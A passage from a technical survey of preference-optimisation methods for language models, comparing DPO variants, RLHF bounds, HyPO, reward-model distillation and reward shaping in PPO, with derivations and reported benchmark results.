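This also limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall. The expression in square brackets starts at zero and can't become negative if the loss on the pair never rises. The preferred response then keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, which is half at λ = 0.5. This is guaranteed only when training on a single pair, because with many pairs the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises.

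Only the rejected response's part of the reward is bounded, with a floor of β·log(1 − λ). The preferred response's part has the same range as in DPO, so the loss can still rise without limit if the preferred response becomes very unlikely. The gradient on the rejected response shrinks as its probability falls. At λ = 0.5, the rejected response's log-probability initially has half the weight of the preferred response's, and 1% after the rejected response's probability falls a hundredfold.

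Bounded-DPO also leaves the KL penalty as weak as before. Cho and colleagues prove that on a single pair, the optimal policy always gives the preferred response, whatever the value of β. This result rules out optima that favour unseen text, but the reference policy still has no influence on the optimum.

Qwen2.5 models trained with Bounded-DPO scored slightly higher than those trained with DPO on IFEval, a set of 541 instructions. The scores were 27.2% and 25.3% with 0.5 billion parameters, and 74.3% and 72.7% with 7 billion. On grade-school mathematics problems, the smaller model scored 30.0% with Bounded-DPO and 27.5% with DPO. Each result comes from a single training run, and the standard error of one IFEval score is about two points, so the IFEval gains could be due to chance. The change in training behaviour is clearer. When the smaller model was trained for 100 passes over a small dataset,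 the preferred responses lost probability under DPO and gained it under Bounded-DPO.

### Nonconvex f-divergences

Displacement also depends on how the objective measures distance from the reference policy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the sum of π_ref·f(t) over all responses, where t = π/π_ref. Choosing f(t) = t·log t recovers the KL divergence. The DPO derivation then gives an implicit reward of β·f′(t) instead of β·log t.

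For well-behaved functions, they prove that this derivation works only if f′(t) goes to −∞ as t approaches zero. Otherwise the optimal policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards can't be recovered from the policy. This condition means that no choice of f can give a method of this kind an implicit reward with a lower bound.

A second condition, needed to avoid displacement, is that f has its minimum at t = 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues show that the loss on the training pairs is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only those in the dataset. The loss is therefore also consistent with an objective that does not penalize moving probability to unseen text. Under that objective, if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the optimal policy gives every response in the data at most c times its reference probability,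 where c is the value of t at which f is lowest. For the KL divergence, c is 1/e, so even the preferred response falls to 37% of its original probability or less.

SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, whose minimum is at t = 1. The implicit reward is β·log(t)/t. It reaches its maximum of β/e when a response is e times as likely as under the reference policy, and declines beyond that point. Below t = 1 it falls steeply and has no lower limit. At β = 0.01, the value used in the paper, making the rejected response 100 times less likely brings the loss on a pair down to about 0.01. DPO would need a log-ratio margin of 460 to reach the same loss. Once the policy has moved a short way under SquaredPO, moving it further therefore does little to reduce the loss.

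The reward therefore has an upper bound but no lower bound, and the loss is unbounded. The gradient is also unbounded, unlike DPO's, which never exceeds β (0.01 here) with respect to the log-probability of a response. SquaredPO's gradient can reach 5.6 for a preferred response that has become 100 times less likely, and more if its probability has fallen further. In this case the unbounded gradient helps against displacement, because it pulls the policy strongly back towards the reference policy.

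Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the original model.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by much less. The win rates show that SquaredPO resists the collapse seen with DPO but barely improved on the original model. Some of its stability may reflect how little it learned, and its settings were not tuned. The paper also acknowledges that its condition on the minimum of f is necessary for preventing displacement but not proven to be sufficient.

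### Sharpness-aware minimisation in logit space

Luo and colleagues leave the DPO loss alone and change the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This steers training away from regions where the loss curves sharply. The full method needs two forward and backward passes per step, so Luo and colleagues move only the output layer, W:

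L(W + ρ·∇_W L/‖∇_W L‖, θ),

where θ stands for the other parameters and ρ is the size of the move. This adds only 2–3% to the training time.

The argument for SAM uses a simplified model in which only the output layer learns. Lowering a rejected token's probability makes the vector p − y grow, and the growth rate of each component depends on the curvature λ in its direction. With ordinary gradient descent, a small step multiplies the component by roughly 1 + ημλ, where η is the learning rate and μ is the squared length of the input features. With SAM, the factor is 1 + ημ(λ − ρ̃λ²), where ρ̃ is a rescaled version of ρ. The correction is largest where the curvature is greatest, which slows the growth that causes the squeezing effect.

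This method fixes the size of the exploratory move, but it does not bound the reward, the loss or the gradient, and the margin still has no finite target. It changes the path of training, so its benefits may depend on how long training lasts.

With Pythia 2.8B, it raised DPO's win rate against the human-preferred responses from 56.4% to 60.5% on dialogue and from 34.8% to 36.6% on summaries. With Mistral 7B, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.1% to 13.9%. But when ρ was 0.01, a hundred times the best value, the dialogue win rate against the supervised model was 65.5%, below the 70.5% of ordinary DPO.

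Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma 2B. The refusal rates on the training requests were as follows.

| Method | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5% |
| DPO | 77.0% |
| DPO with logit-space SAM | 81.4% |
| DPO on pairs with low CHES scores | 84.6% |
| Both remedies | 93.2% |

The two remedies work well together, which makes sense because one changes the data and the other changes the optimiser. But this was a mild test, because DPO lowered the refusal rate by only 3.5 points here, compared with almost 26 in Razin and colleagues' run with the same model. On held-out requests, changing the optimiser alone raised the refusal rate from 70.8% to 75.4%. These figures are consistent with a test set of 65 requests, in which case the difference would be three refusals.

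### Normalised implicit rewards

A more direct remedy is to prevent the pair's combined probability from falling. Im and colleagues illustrate it with three responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In the only labelled comparison, B is preferred to A. DPO can lower the probabilities of both A and B, which makes the unseen response C more likely. If A and B must keep their combined probability of 0.7, a margin of 2 requires probabilities of 0.11 for A and 0.59 for B, and C stays at 0.3.

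Their method, N-DPO, adds a penalty to the loss:

λ·[log((π̄_θ(y_w|x) + π̄_θ(y_l|x))/(π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x)))]².

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and the bar means that each probability is raised to the power 1/length, which gives an average probability per token. N-DPO uses the same averaging in the DPO part of the loss. The averaging keeps the penalty stable for long responses, but N-DPO then doesn't preserve the pair's actual combined probability in the way the three-response example suggests. If a preferred response has 200 tokens and its average probability per token rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while that of the rejected response falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the penalty is zero even though the preferred response has become about e^45 times as likely.

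As long as the penalty keeps the sum constant, the preferred response's probability can't fall while the rejected one's does. It also can't exceed the sum, so if the two start out equal, the preferred response's average log-ratio per token is at most log 2. This puts a soft ceiling on the preferred response's half of the reward, but the rejected response's half has no floor, and neither the penalty nor its gradient has an upper limit.

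N-DPO did better than DPO on all three models that Im and colleagues trained. The first two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two give the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | DPO win rate | N-DPO win rate | DPO, change on tests | N-DPO, change on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
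| OLMo 7B | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

Some of the gain may come from averaging over tokens, though Im and colleagues report that the penalty improves results beyond averaging alone. Adding the same penalty to SimPO, which already averages, slightly lowered the win rate on Mistral and Llama but raised it from 5.2% to 8.7% on OLMo. OLMo's average on the other tests, however, dropped by 4.8 points, compared with 0.7 without the penalty.

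### When both probabilities should fall

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that training should sometimes lower the preferred response's probability, because the better of two responses may still be far from the best. All these remedies treat such a fall as a fault. The closed form for the RLHF optimum supports the paper's argument. It multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so any response with a reward below β·log Z should become less likely. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses have a reward of 1 and nearly all the others have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, a rare response with a reward of 0.5 should lose a third of its probability, even though reliable judges would prefer it in almost every comparison the data are likely to contain.

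In Song and colleagues' example, three responses have two features each, with values (1, 0) for y_1, (½, ½) for y_2 and (0, 1) for y_3. Rewards and policy scores are both linear in these features, the reference policy is uniform, and the data compare only y_1 and y_2. The paper prints reward weights of 10 and 1, which would make y_1 the best response, but its conclusion holds only if the weights are swapped. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparisons between y_1 and y_2 then show that the second feature is better than the first, which implies under the linear model that y_3 is better still. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives y_3 a probability of 98.9%, and the probability of y_2 falls from 33% to 1.1% even though judges nearly always prefer it to y_1.

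This is the same kind of extrapolation that turned "the film was good" into "good good good good". In both cases, training moves the model past the preferred response, in the direction away from the rejected one. This helps only if responses keep getting better in that direction.

Song and colleagues also tested the idea with 100 responses described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses and left the best response out of the data. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best one. In a second test, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO made the unseen responses more likely on average, although the data contained no information about their quality. This increase is puzzling. If each response had a separate score, the starting policy was uniform and training used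 plain gradient descent, the unseen responses could only lose probability, for the reason given above for Fisch and colleagues' setting. Some other detail of the experiment, such as the optimiser, must explain the increase.

A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own, and developers need to check which responses gain probability. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, harmful responses gained probability, so Song and colleagues' defence does not apply there.

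## Explicit reward models and limits on drift from the reference policy

Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution, and in both, the KL penalty no longer limits drift from the reference policy when one response is always preferred to another. RLHF may still overfit less in practice, because it trains the policy on a reward model's scores rather than directly on the preference labels. How much this helps depends on how large the scores can become and on how training affects responses missing from the data.

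### Underfitted reward models

Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF benefits from underfitting, since a trained reward model learns only a finite reward gap between two responses even when all the labels agree, partly because developers regularise it. Suppose the gap is 3 and the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability. At the RLHF optimum, the odds of the losing response are then e^(−3/β), which is about 1 to 20 at β = 1 and 3 to 4 at β = 10. With an infinite gap, the odds would be zero at both values, so underfitting restores the effect of β.

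A DPO run that stops early also ends with a finite implicit reward gap, so the reward model's advantage here is one of degree. In RLHF, the reward gap is fixed before the developer chooses β, so a tenfold increase in β shrinks the optimal margin tenfold. In DPO, β also affects how fast the implicit reward grows. With the freely adjustable margin discussed earlier, a DPO run that reaches h = 73 at β = 0.1 would reach about 12 at β = 1 in the same training time. In RLHF, a reward gap that gives an optimal margin of 73 at β = 0.1 would give 7.3 at β = 1.

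A reward model isn't guaranteed to underfit, because a larger or longer-trained model can come closer to an infinite gap between scores. Guaranteeing a finite gap requires an explicit limit on the scores.

### The 2R/β bound

Song and colleagues assume such a limit. Suppose every score lies between −R and R, and the RLHF objective is J(π) = E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). As in the earlier argument for IPO's reward, the optimal policy π* satisfies J(π*) ≥ J(π_ref), so β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is at most the gain in average score over the reference policy. Both averages lie between −R and R, so the gain is at most 2R, and KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

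With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on KL divergence is 20 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The actual divergence is often much smaller. If one in ten of the reference policy's responses scores 1 and the rest score −1, the optimal policy almost always gives a response that scores 1, and its divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The divergence comes near the limit only when high scores are extremely rare. If one response in 24 million scores 1, it is about 16 nats.

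The bound holds for any policy whose J is at least J(π_ref), whether or not the policy is optimal. An unfinished PPO run may not meet this condition, because PPO's updates are noisy and the run can end at a policy with a lower J, in which case the divergence has no limit. A developer can check the condition during training by confirming that the average score minus β·KL has not fallen below its starting value.

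The bound is only as good as R, the limit on the reward. Song and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards in PPO, but only clipping fixes R, as explained earlier. They also concede that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if the reward model could give a response an infinite score.

### Global and partial coverage

A reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses matter only if the policy produces them. Song and colleagues formalise this through coverage, assuming that the reference policy generated the responses in the preference data.

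Global coverage requires a constant C such that π(y|x) ≤ C·π_ref(y|x) for every response and every possible policy π. For any response, some policy produces it with probability 1, so π_ref must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Partial coverage requires the inequality only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref, so the constant never has to be larger and may be much smaller.

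Song and colleagues use these constants to limit how far a policy's J can fall short of the optimum. The shortfall is at most the average error in the reward over the responses of the trained and optimal policies. But training controls the error only on the reference policy's responses, and the error can be larger by a factor of C on the other policies' responses. The shortfall is therefore at most proportional to C times the square root of the mean squared error. For DPO, C is the global constant. For RLHF with bounded scores, the partial constant is enough, because the 2R/β bound keeps the policy within a known divergence.

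For a language model, the global constant is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 possible responses of 53 tokens, so at least one has a probability below 10^(−249) and C must exceed 10^249. The partial constant can also be very large, because a policy 20 nats from the reference can produce one response half the time even if that response is more than 10^17 times rarer under the reference policy. The exact RLHF optimum cannot do this, since its density ratio is at most e^(2R/β), or about 500 million in the same case. Even that factor is too large for the bound to be informative at any realistic level of reward error. The theorems explain why RLHF should be safer when data are missing, but they can't be used to predict how much safer.

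The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes the separation to exploration, because online methods generate their own responses and can find good ones that are missing from the data. This may well be an advantage in practice, but the proof relies instead on the bounded reward and the KL penalty, which keep the policy close to responses that the reference policy already gives.

### A response missing from the data

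The theorems above give upper limits on the shortfall, so a larger constant for DPO does not by itself prove that DPO does worse. Song and colleagues therefore construct a case where DPO can fail completely. The case has three responses, and the reference policy never gives y_3. In the table, y_1 has a reward 0.1 higher than y_2, and β = 0.1.

| Policy | y_1 | y_2 | y_3 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
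| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| RLHF optimum | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0.11 |
| DPO solution A | 66% | 24% | 9.5% | Infinite |
| DPO solution B | 7% | 3% | 90% | Infinite |

RLHF multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so y_3 stays at zero. DPO compares only y_1 and y_2, and their log-ratio margin is 1 in each of the last three rows, so all three policies have the lowest possible DPO loss. Song and colleagues also make a more generous assumption, that the implicit rewards are close to the true rewards in absolute terms, not just in their differences. Solution A still qualifies, because its implicit rewards for y_1 and y_2 are only 0.01 too low.

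IPO fails in the same way. If judges prefer y_1 to y_2 80% of the time, the IPO loss at β = 0.1 is lowest when the margin is 3. A policy that gives y_1, y_2 and y_3 probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0% minimises the loss, and so does one that gives them 9.5%, 0.5% and 90%. (The paper has a target of p/β instead of the (2p − 1)/(2β) given earlier, but neither target constrains y_3.) IPO's bounded reward does not prevent this, because a loss on pairs constrains only the responses in those pairs.

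Infinite divergence is an idealisation, since a softmax never gives a response zero probability, but the divergence can still be large. If the reference probability of y_3 were e^(−200), as it might be for a long text, a policy that produced it 9.5% of the time would add about 19 nats to the divergence. The construction also shows only that a bad policy can minimise the loss. Whether training reaches such a policy depends on shared parameters, as with the degenerate DPO optima described earlier.

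The reference policy can also cover a response too thinly. In another of Song and colleagues' constructions, one response is rare under the reference policy and its implicit reward is far too high. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, its error is 10, and every other reward is exactly right, the mean squared error is only 0.01. But at β = 0.1 the error multiplies the response's odds by e^100, so the policy produces almost nothing else. Its KL divergence is only log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so a limit of 20 nats would not exclude it. A reward model with the same error would lead RLHF to the same policy. If the true rewards and the scores all lie between −1 and 1, however, no error can exceed 2, so bounded scores limit the reward error as well as the divergence.

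### HyPO: an online KL penalty for DPO

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), also from Song and colleagues, gives DPO some of RLHF's protection without a reward model. Ideally, one would discard every policy whose divergence exceeds 2R/β and minimise the DPO loss over the rest. That search is impossible in practice, so HyPO minimises

DPO loss + λ·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where λ is a setting that the developer tunes. The DPO loss uses the fixed preference pairs. To estimate the KL term, HyPO samples two new responses per prompt from the current policy and compares their log-ratios to the reference policy. It then makes the response with the higher log-ratio less likely relative to the other. Nobody has to label these responses. If the policy began to give y_3 in the example above, y_3 would turn up in the samples and the penalty would push it back down.

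The extra term does not give the labelled pairs a finite target. KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) heavily penalizes giving responses that the reference policy almost never gives, but only lightly penalizes dropping responses that it does give. Removing a response with a reference probability of 10% and rescaling the others adds only 0.11 nats. With a small λ, the DPO loss on a pair with unanimous labels still falls as the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

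Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with one pass over the preference data and β = 0.05. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries. The results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
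| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO clearly reduced divergence at both model sizes. Its gain in win rate is convincing for the larger model but less so for the smaller one, where the runs varied more. λ was only 0.0001, so at the end of training the penalty added about 0.005 to the larger model's loss, compared with an initial DPO loss of 0.69. When Song and colleagues extended training of the larger model to five passes, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO.

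At β = 0.05, with scores between −2 and 2, the 2R/β bound would allow an RLHF policy to drift by up to 80 nats from the reference policy, which is more than the 69 nats that DPO reached. If RLHF stays closer to the reference policy than DPO does in such a task, the bound alone cannot explain the difference.

For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also penalized response length in this experiment, which may explain part of its lead on AlpacaEval.

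HyPO uses less memory than PPO because it needs neither a reward model nor a critic, but sampling makes it slower than DPO. The chat run took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO on the same eight processors. HyPO's win rate on TL;DR was also lower than published PPO results. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward, an advantage that adding a KL term would not provide.

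### Reward model distillation

Fisch and colleagues bring the reward model back but keep DPO's offline training. They train a reward model on the preference data, use it once to score the responses, and then fit the policy by minimising

(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) − βh)²,

where h is the log-ratio margin of y_1 over y_2. This reward model distillation regresses the policy's implicit reward gap on the gap between two finite scores. If the scores differ by 3 and β = 0.1, the target for h is 30. The targets are finite but not bounded, because a reward model with larger score gaps produces larger margins.

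IPO is the special case in which every labelled pair has a score gap of 1/2. A reward model can instead give close comparisons a smaller gap than clear ones, even if each pair has only one label, because it learns from similar pairs. Its gaps are also additive, so the gap between y_1 and y_3 equals the gap between y_1 and y_2 plus the gap between y_2 and y_3. IPO's targets conflict when all three pairs are labelled. At β = 0.1, labels that rank y_1 above y_2 and y_2 above y_3 produce a margin of 10 between y_1 and y_3. Another label that ranks y_1 above y_3 should increase confidence in this order, but its target is 5, so it reduces the margin to 6.7.

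Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation has the same optimum as RLHF with the same scores if the training pairs cover every response that the reference policy can give. The pairs don't need preference labels, so a developer can add more and score them with the reward model. With only the original preference pairs, the loss fixes the margins within those pairs but constrains a missing response such as y_3 no more than DPO and IPO do.

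Distillation can also copy a bad reward model faithfully. The pessimistic version therefore uses a set of plausible reward models and seeks the policy with the best result under the least favourable of them, where the result is the gain in average score over the reference policy minus the usual KL penalty. In practice, Fisch and colleagues minimise

min over r in the set of (distillation loss for r) + γ·KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

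with γ setting the strength of the second term. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from HyPO's. It becomes infinite if the policy completely drops a response that the reference policy gives, so it opposes the collapse that HyPO's penalty tolerates. But it is weak against additions. Moving 9.5% of the probability to y_3, as in solution A, costs only 0.1 nats.

The theorem that links this loss to the worst-case objective is too broad. It states that the best pessimistic policy is always the RLHF optimum for one of the reward models in the set. Suppose that the reference policy is uniform over two responses and the set contains two reward models with opposite scores. Any move away from the reference policy lowers the expected reward under one of them, so the best pessimistic policy is the reference policy, which is neither model's optimum. The proof swaps a maximum and a minimum,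 which is valid if the set also contains every weighted average of its reward models. A finite ensemble does not contain all these averages, so the support for the ensemble method is mainly experimental.

### Distillation with length-biased preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR summaries with a deliberate length bias in the data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences and used it to relabel every pair, so they had a known standard for judging the results. Among pairs whose lengths differed by at least 10%, the oracle labeled the longer summary as better 61% of the time. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which this rate ranged from 20% to 80% across sets. A method that learned to favor short summaries from a set where they usually won would do badly by the oracle's standard.

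All policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. Fisch and colleagues tuned β separately for each method and used a validation set to choose among the trained policies. The ensemble version distilled from five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias.

| Share of pairs won by the longer summary | Best method | Comparison with DPO and IPO |
|---|---|---|
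| 50% or less | Generally the ensemble version | All distillation methods significantly better |
| More than 60% | Distillation from one reward model | Significantly better |

A version of DPO with the KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) penalty but no reward model showed no advantage over the distillation methods, so the reward model's scores seem to matter more than the extra penalty. IPO also has a finite target, so having one can't fully explain the distillation results. Distillation also gives each pair its own target, and the reward model may generalise better from the labels.

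Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the source of the bias and built the five subsets around it, which gave the ensemble an advantage over the other methods. When short summaries usually won in the training set, the policy most often matched the reward models biased toward long ones. The oracle was also a reward model, so the test may have favoured methods that learn from reward models.

Without an artificial bias, the gains nearly disappeared. On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the win rate against the supervised model was 65.8% for the ensemble, 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 64.2% for DPO. In a direct comparison, DPO and distillation from one reward model each won 48.2% of the time. Distillation appears most useful when the preference data are misleading.

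### Generalisation of implicit and explicit rewards

RLHF and DPO differ in more than the range of the reward. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response, while DPO's implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the response's tokens. The two rewards can generalise differently even if neither is bounded.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured how often explicit and implicit reward models rank the preferred response above the rejected one. They trained three language models on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on new pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on the same dataset. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of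 experiments, by about three percentage points on average. The table gives the accuracies for HH-RLHF, a dataset of human-labelled conversations.

| Model trained on HH-RLHF | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

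The size of the rewards cannot directly explain this gap, because accuracy depends only on which of two responses has the higher reward. Overfitting to wrong labels could still lower accuracy, but so could any other difference between the two kinds of learned reward.

The gap also affects trained policies. Lin and colleagues ran DPO repeatedly on Gemma 2B, each time sampling new responses and using a reward to label the preferred and rejected ones. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. Both runs started from the same DPO model, which had a win rate of 10.1%, and used the same unbounded loss, so the difference comes from the quality of the new labels.

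*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to produce them. This counts against one proposed explanation for the poorer performance of implicit rewards, that they have a harder task because the same model must learn to do both. An implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a gap of δ while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-trillion response would still be very rare. The paper confirms this with a 1-billion-parameter model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time,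 compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the same language model never generated a correct route.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to implicit rewards' reliance on particular tokens. When training raises an explicit reward for one response, it tends to raise the reward of others with similar internal representations. Raising an implicit reward makes specific tokens more likely, which may not raise the reward of a paraphrase in different words and may even lower it. They trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback with six language models. The implicit rewards were less robust when the test responses had been paraphrased or translated, but did as well as the explicit ones or better when tested on mathematics and code.

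Lin and colleagues also found exceptions. With Gemma 2B trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit reward model on two of the five other datasets. It also scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. An explicit reward model is therefore not always more accurate, and an advantage of RLHF over DPO may come from better generalisation, limits on the scores, or both.

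## Bounding the reward in reinforcement learning

Reward models don't produce bounded scores by themselves, so a developer who wants a bound has to impose it before the policy update, a step called reward shaping. Most tests of reward shaping use PPO, which performs several calculations on a score before using it to update the policy.

### From score to policy update in PPO

The implementation used by Fu and colleagues works as follows.

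1. The policy generates a response and the reward model gives it a score, r. Very long responses lose some of their score.
2. A shaping function turns r into the reward r_RL.
3. Every token receives a reward of −β·k, where k is the log of the ratio between the token's probability under the policy and under the reference policy. The last token also receives r_RL.
4. The return at a token is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the response, with each reward multiplied by a discount γ for every token of delay.
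5. A second network, the critic, predicts the return at each token. Its loss is the squared difference between prediction and return.
6. The advantage of a token measures how much better the response turned out than the critic predicted. Prediction errors at later tokens count for less, by a factor of γλ per token.
7. PPO normalises the advantages within a batch, then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. Once a token's probability has moved in that direction by about 20%, it has no further incentive to move in that batch.

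Ignoring the KL term, suppose the critic predicts a return of 2 at every token, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. A response that scores 3 gives the critic a squared error of 1. If the reward model mistakenly gives a response a score of 20, the squared error is 324, so this response counts as much in the critic's loss as 324 responses that score 3. The advantage of its last token is 18 instead of 1, and the advantage 20 tokens earlier is 6.5 instead of 0.36.

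An extreme reward also distorts training on other responses in two ways. In a batch of 100 advantages, if one is 18 and the rest have a magnitude of about 1, the outlier doubles the standard deviation, so normalisation halves the weight of all the others. The critic also learns to predict higher returns for similar text, which lowers the advantages of good responses with ordinary scores. PPO's limit on probability changes doesn't prevent either effect, because PPO applies it after calculating the advantages.

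The KL term does little to offset a mistaken score of 20. At β = 0.005, a value that Fu and colleagues have used, the penalty for 100 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.1 each totals 0.05. If r_RL has to lie between 0 and 1, the mistaken score can raise the return by at most 1.

### Shaping functions compared

Shaping functions differ in whether they have an upper limit, a lower limit or both, and in whether those limits move during training. The table applies six shaping functions to four centred scores. A centred score, z, is the response's score minus that of a reference response to the same prompt. For functions that depend on other scores, the table uses a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 2, a minimum of −2 and a maximum of 6.

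| Function | Definition | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling of 3 | min(z, 3) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean–standard deviation | (z − mean)/s.d. | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Running clip | z, cut off at one s.d. either side of the mean | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Min–max | (z − min)/(max − min) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(z) | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.002 |
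| Sigmoid | σ(z) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

The fixed ceiling and the log-sigmoid bound the reward only from above. The running clip, min–max normalisation and the sigmoid bound it on both sides, although the clip's limits move with the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Mean–standard deviation normalisation does not bound it at all. Fu and colleagues apply the sigmoid and log-sigmoid to centred scores, and the running clip and both normalisations to raw scores.

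Min–max and mean–standard deviation normalization are linear, so at any moment they only rescale the KL coefficient β. In the example, min–max multiplies β by 8 and mean–standard deviation multiplies it by 2. Some of the benefit of a bounded reward may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty. This may also be true of the sigmoid, because its slope is never more than 1/4.

### The probabilistic case for the log-sigmoid

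*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives the log-sigmoid from a definition of what training should achieve. It calls a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and takes the ideal policy to be the reference policy conditioned on the response being good. By Bayes' rule, this policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·p(good | x, y).

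Raising the last factor, p(good | x, y), to the power 1/β controls how far the policy moves from π_ref. The resulting distribution matches the RLHF optimum from the first section, which is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_RL/β), if r_RL = log p(good | x, y). If a good response is one that beats the reference response, then p(good | x, y) = σ(z) under the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward is log σ(z).

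The paper illustrates the effect with two responses that beat the reference response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. At β = 1, the raw score multiplies the odds of the better one by 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. A tenfold change is difficult to justify for such a small difference in quality.

At the low end of the scale, however, the log-sigmoid keeps the incentive to improve very bad responses, which the sigmoid almost removes. If the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the log-sigmoid multiplies the odds of the better response by about 10, as the raw score does, whereas the sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01.

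Taking the log-sigmoid of each reward is useful when there are several rewards to add. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum, which favours neither response. If the two judgements are independent, the sum of the log-sigmoids is the log of the probability that a response is good in both respects. Using this sum as the reward multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 1.8.

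The choice of reference matters because the log-sigmoid is almost linear for scores well below the reference and almost flat for scores well above it. For helpfulness, the paper uses the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the supervised model's responses to the same prompt. For harmlessness, it uses refusals such as "I can't answer that".

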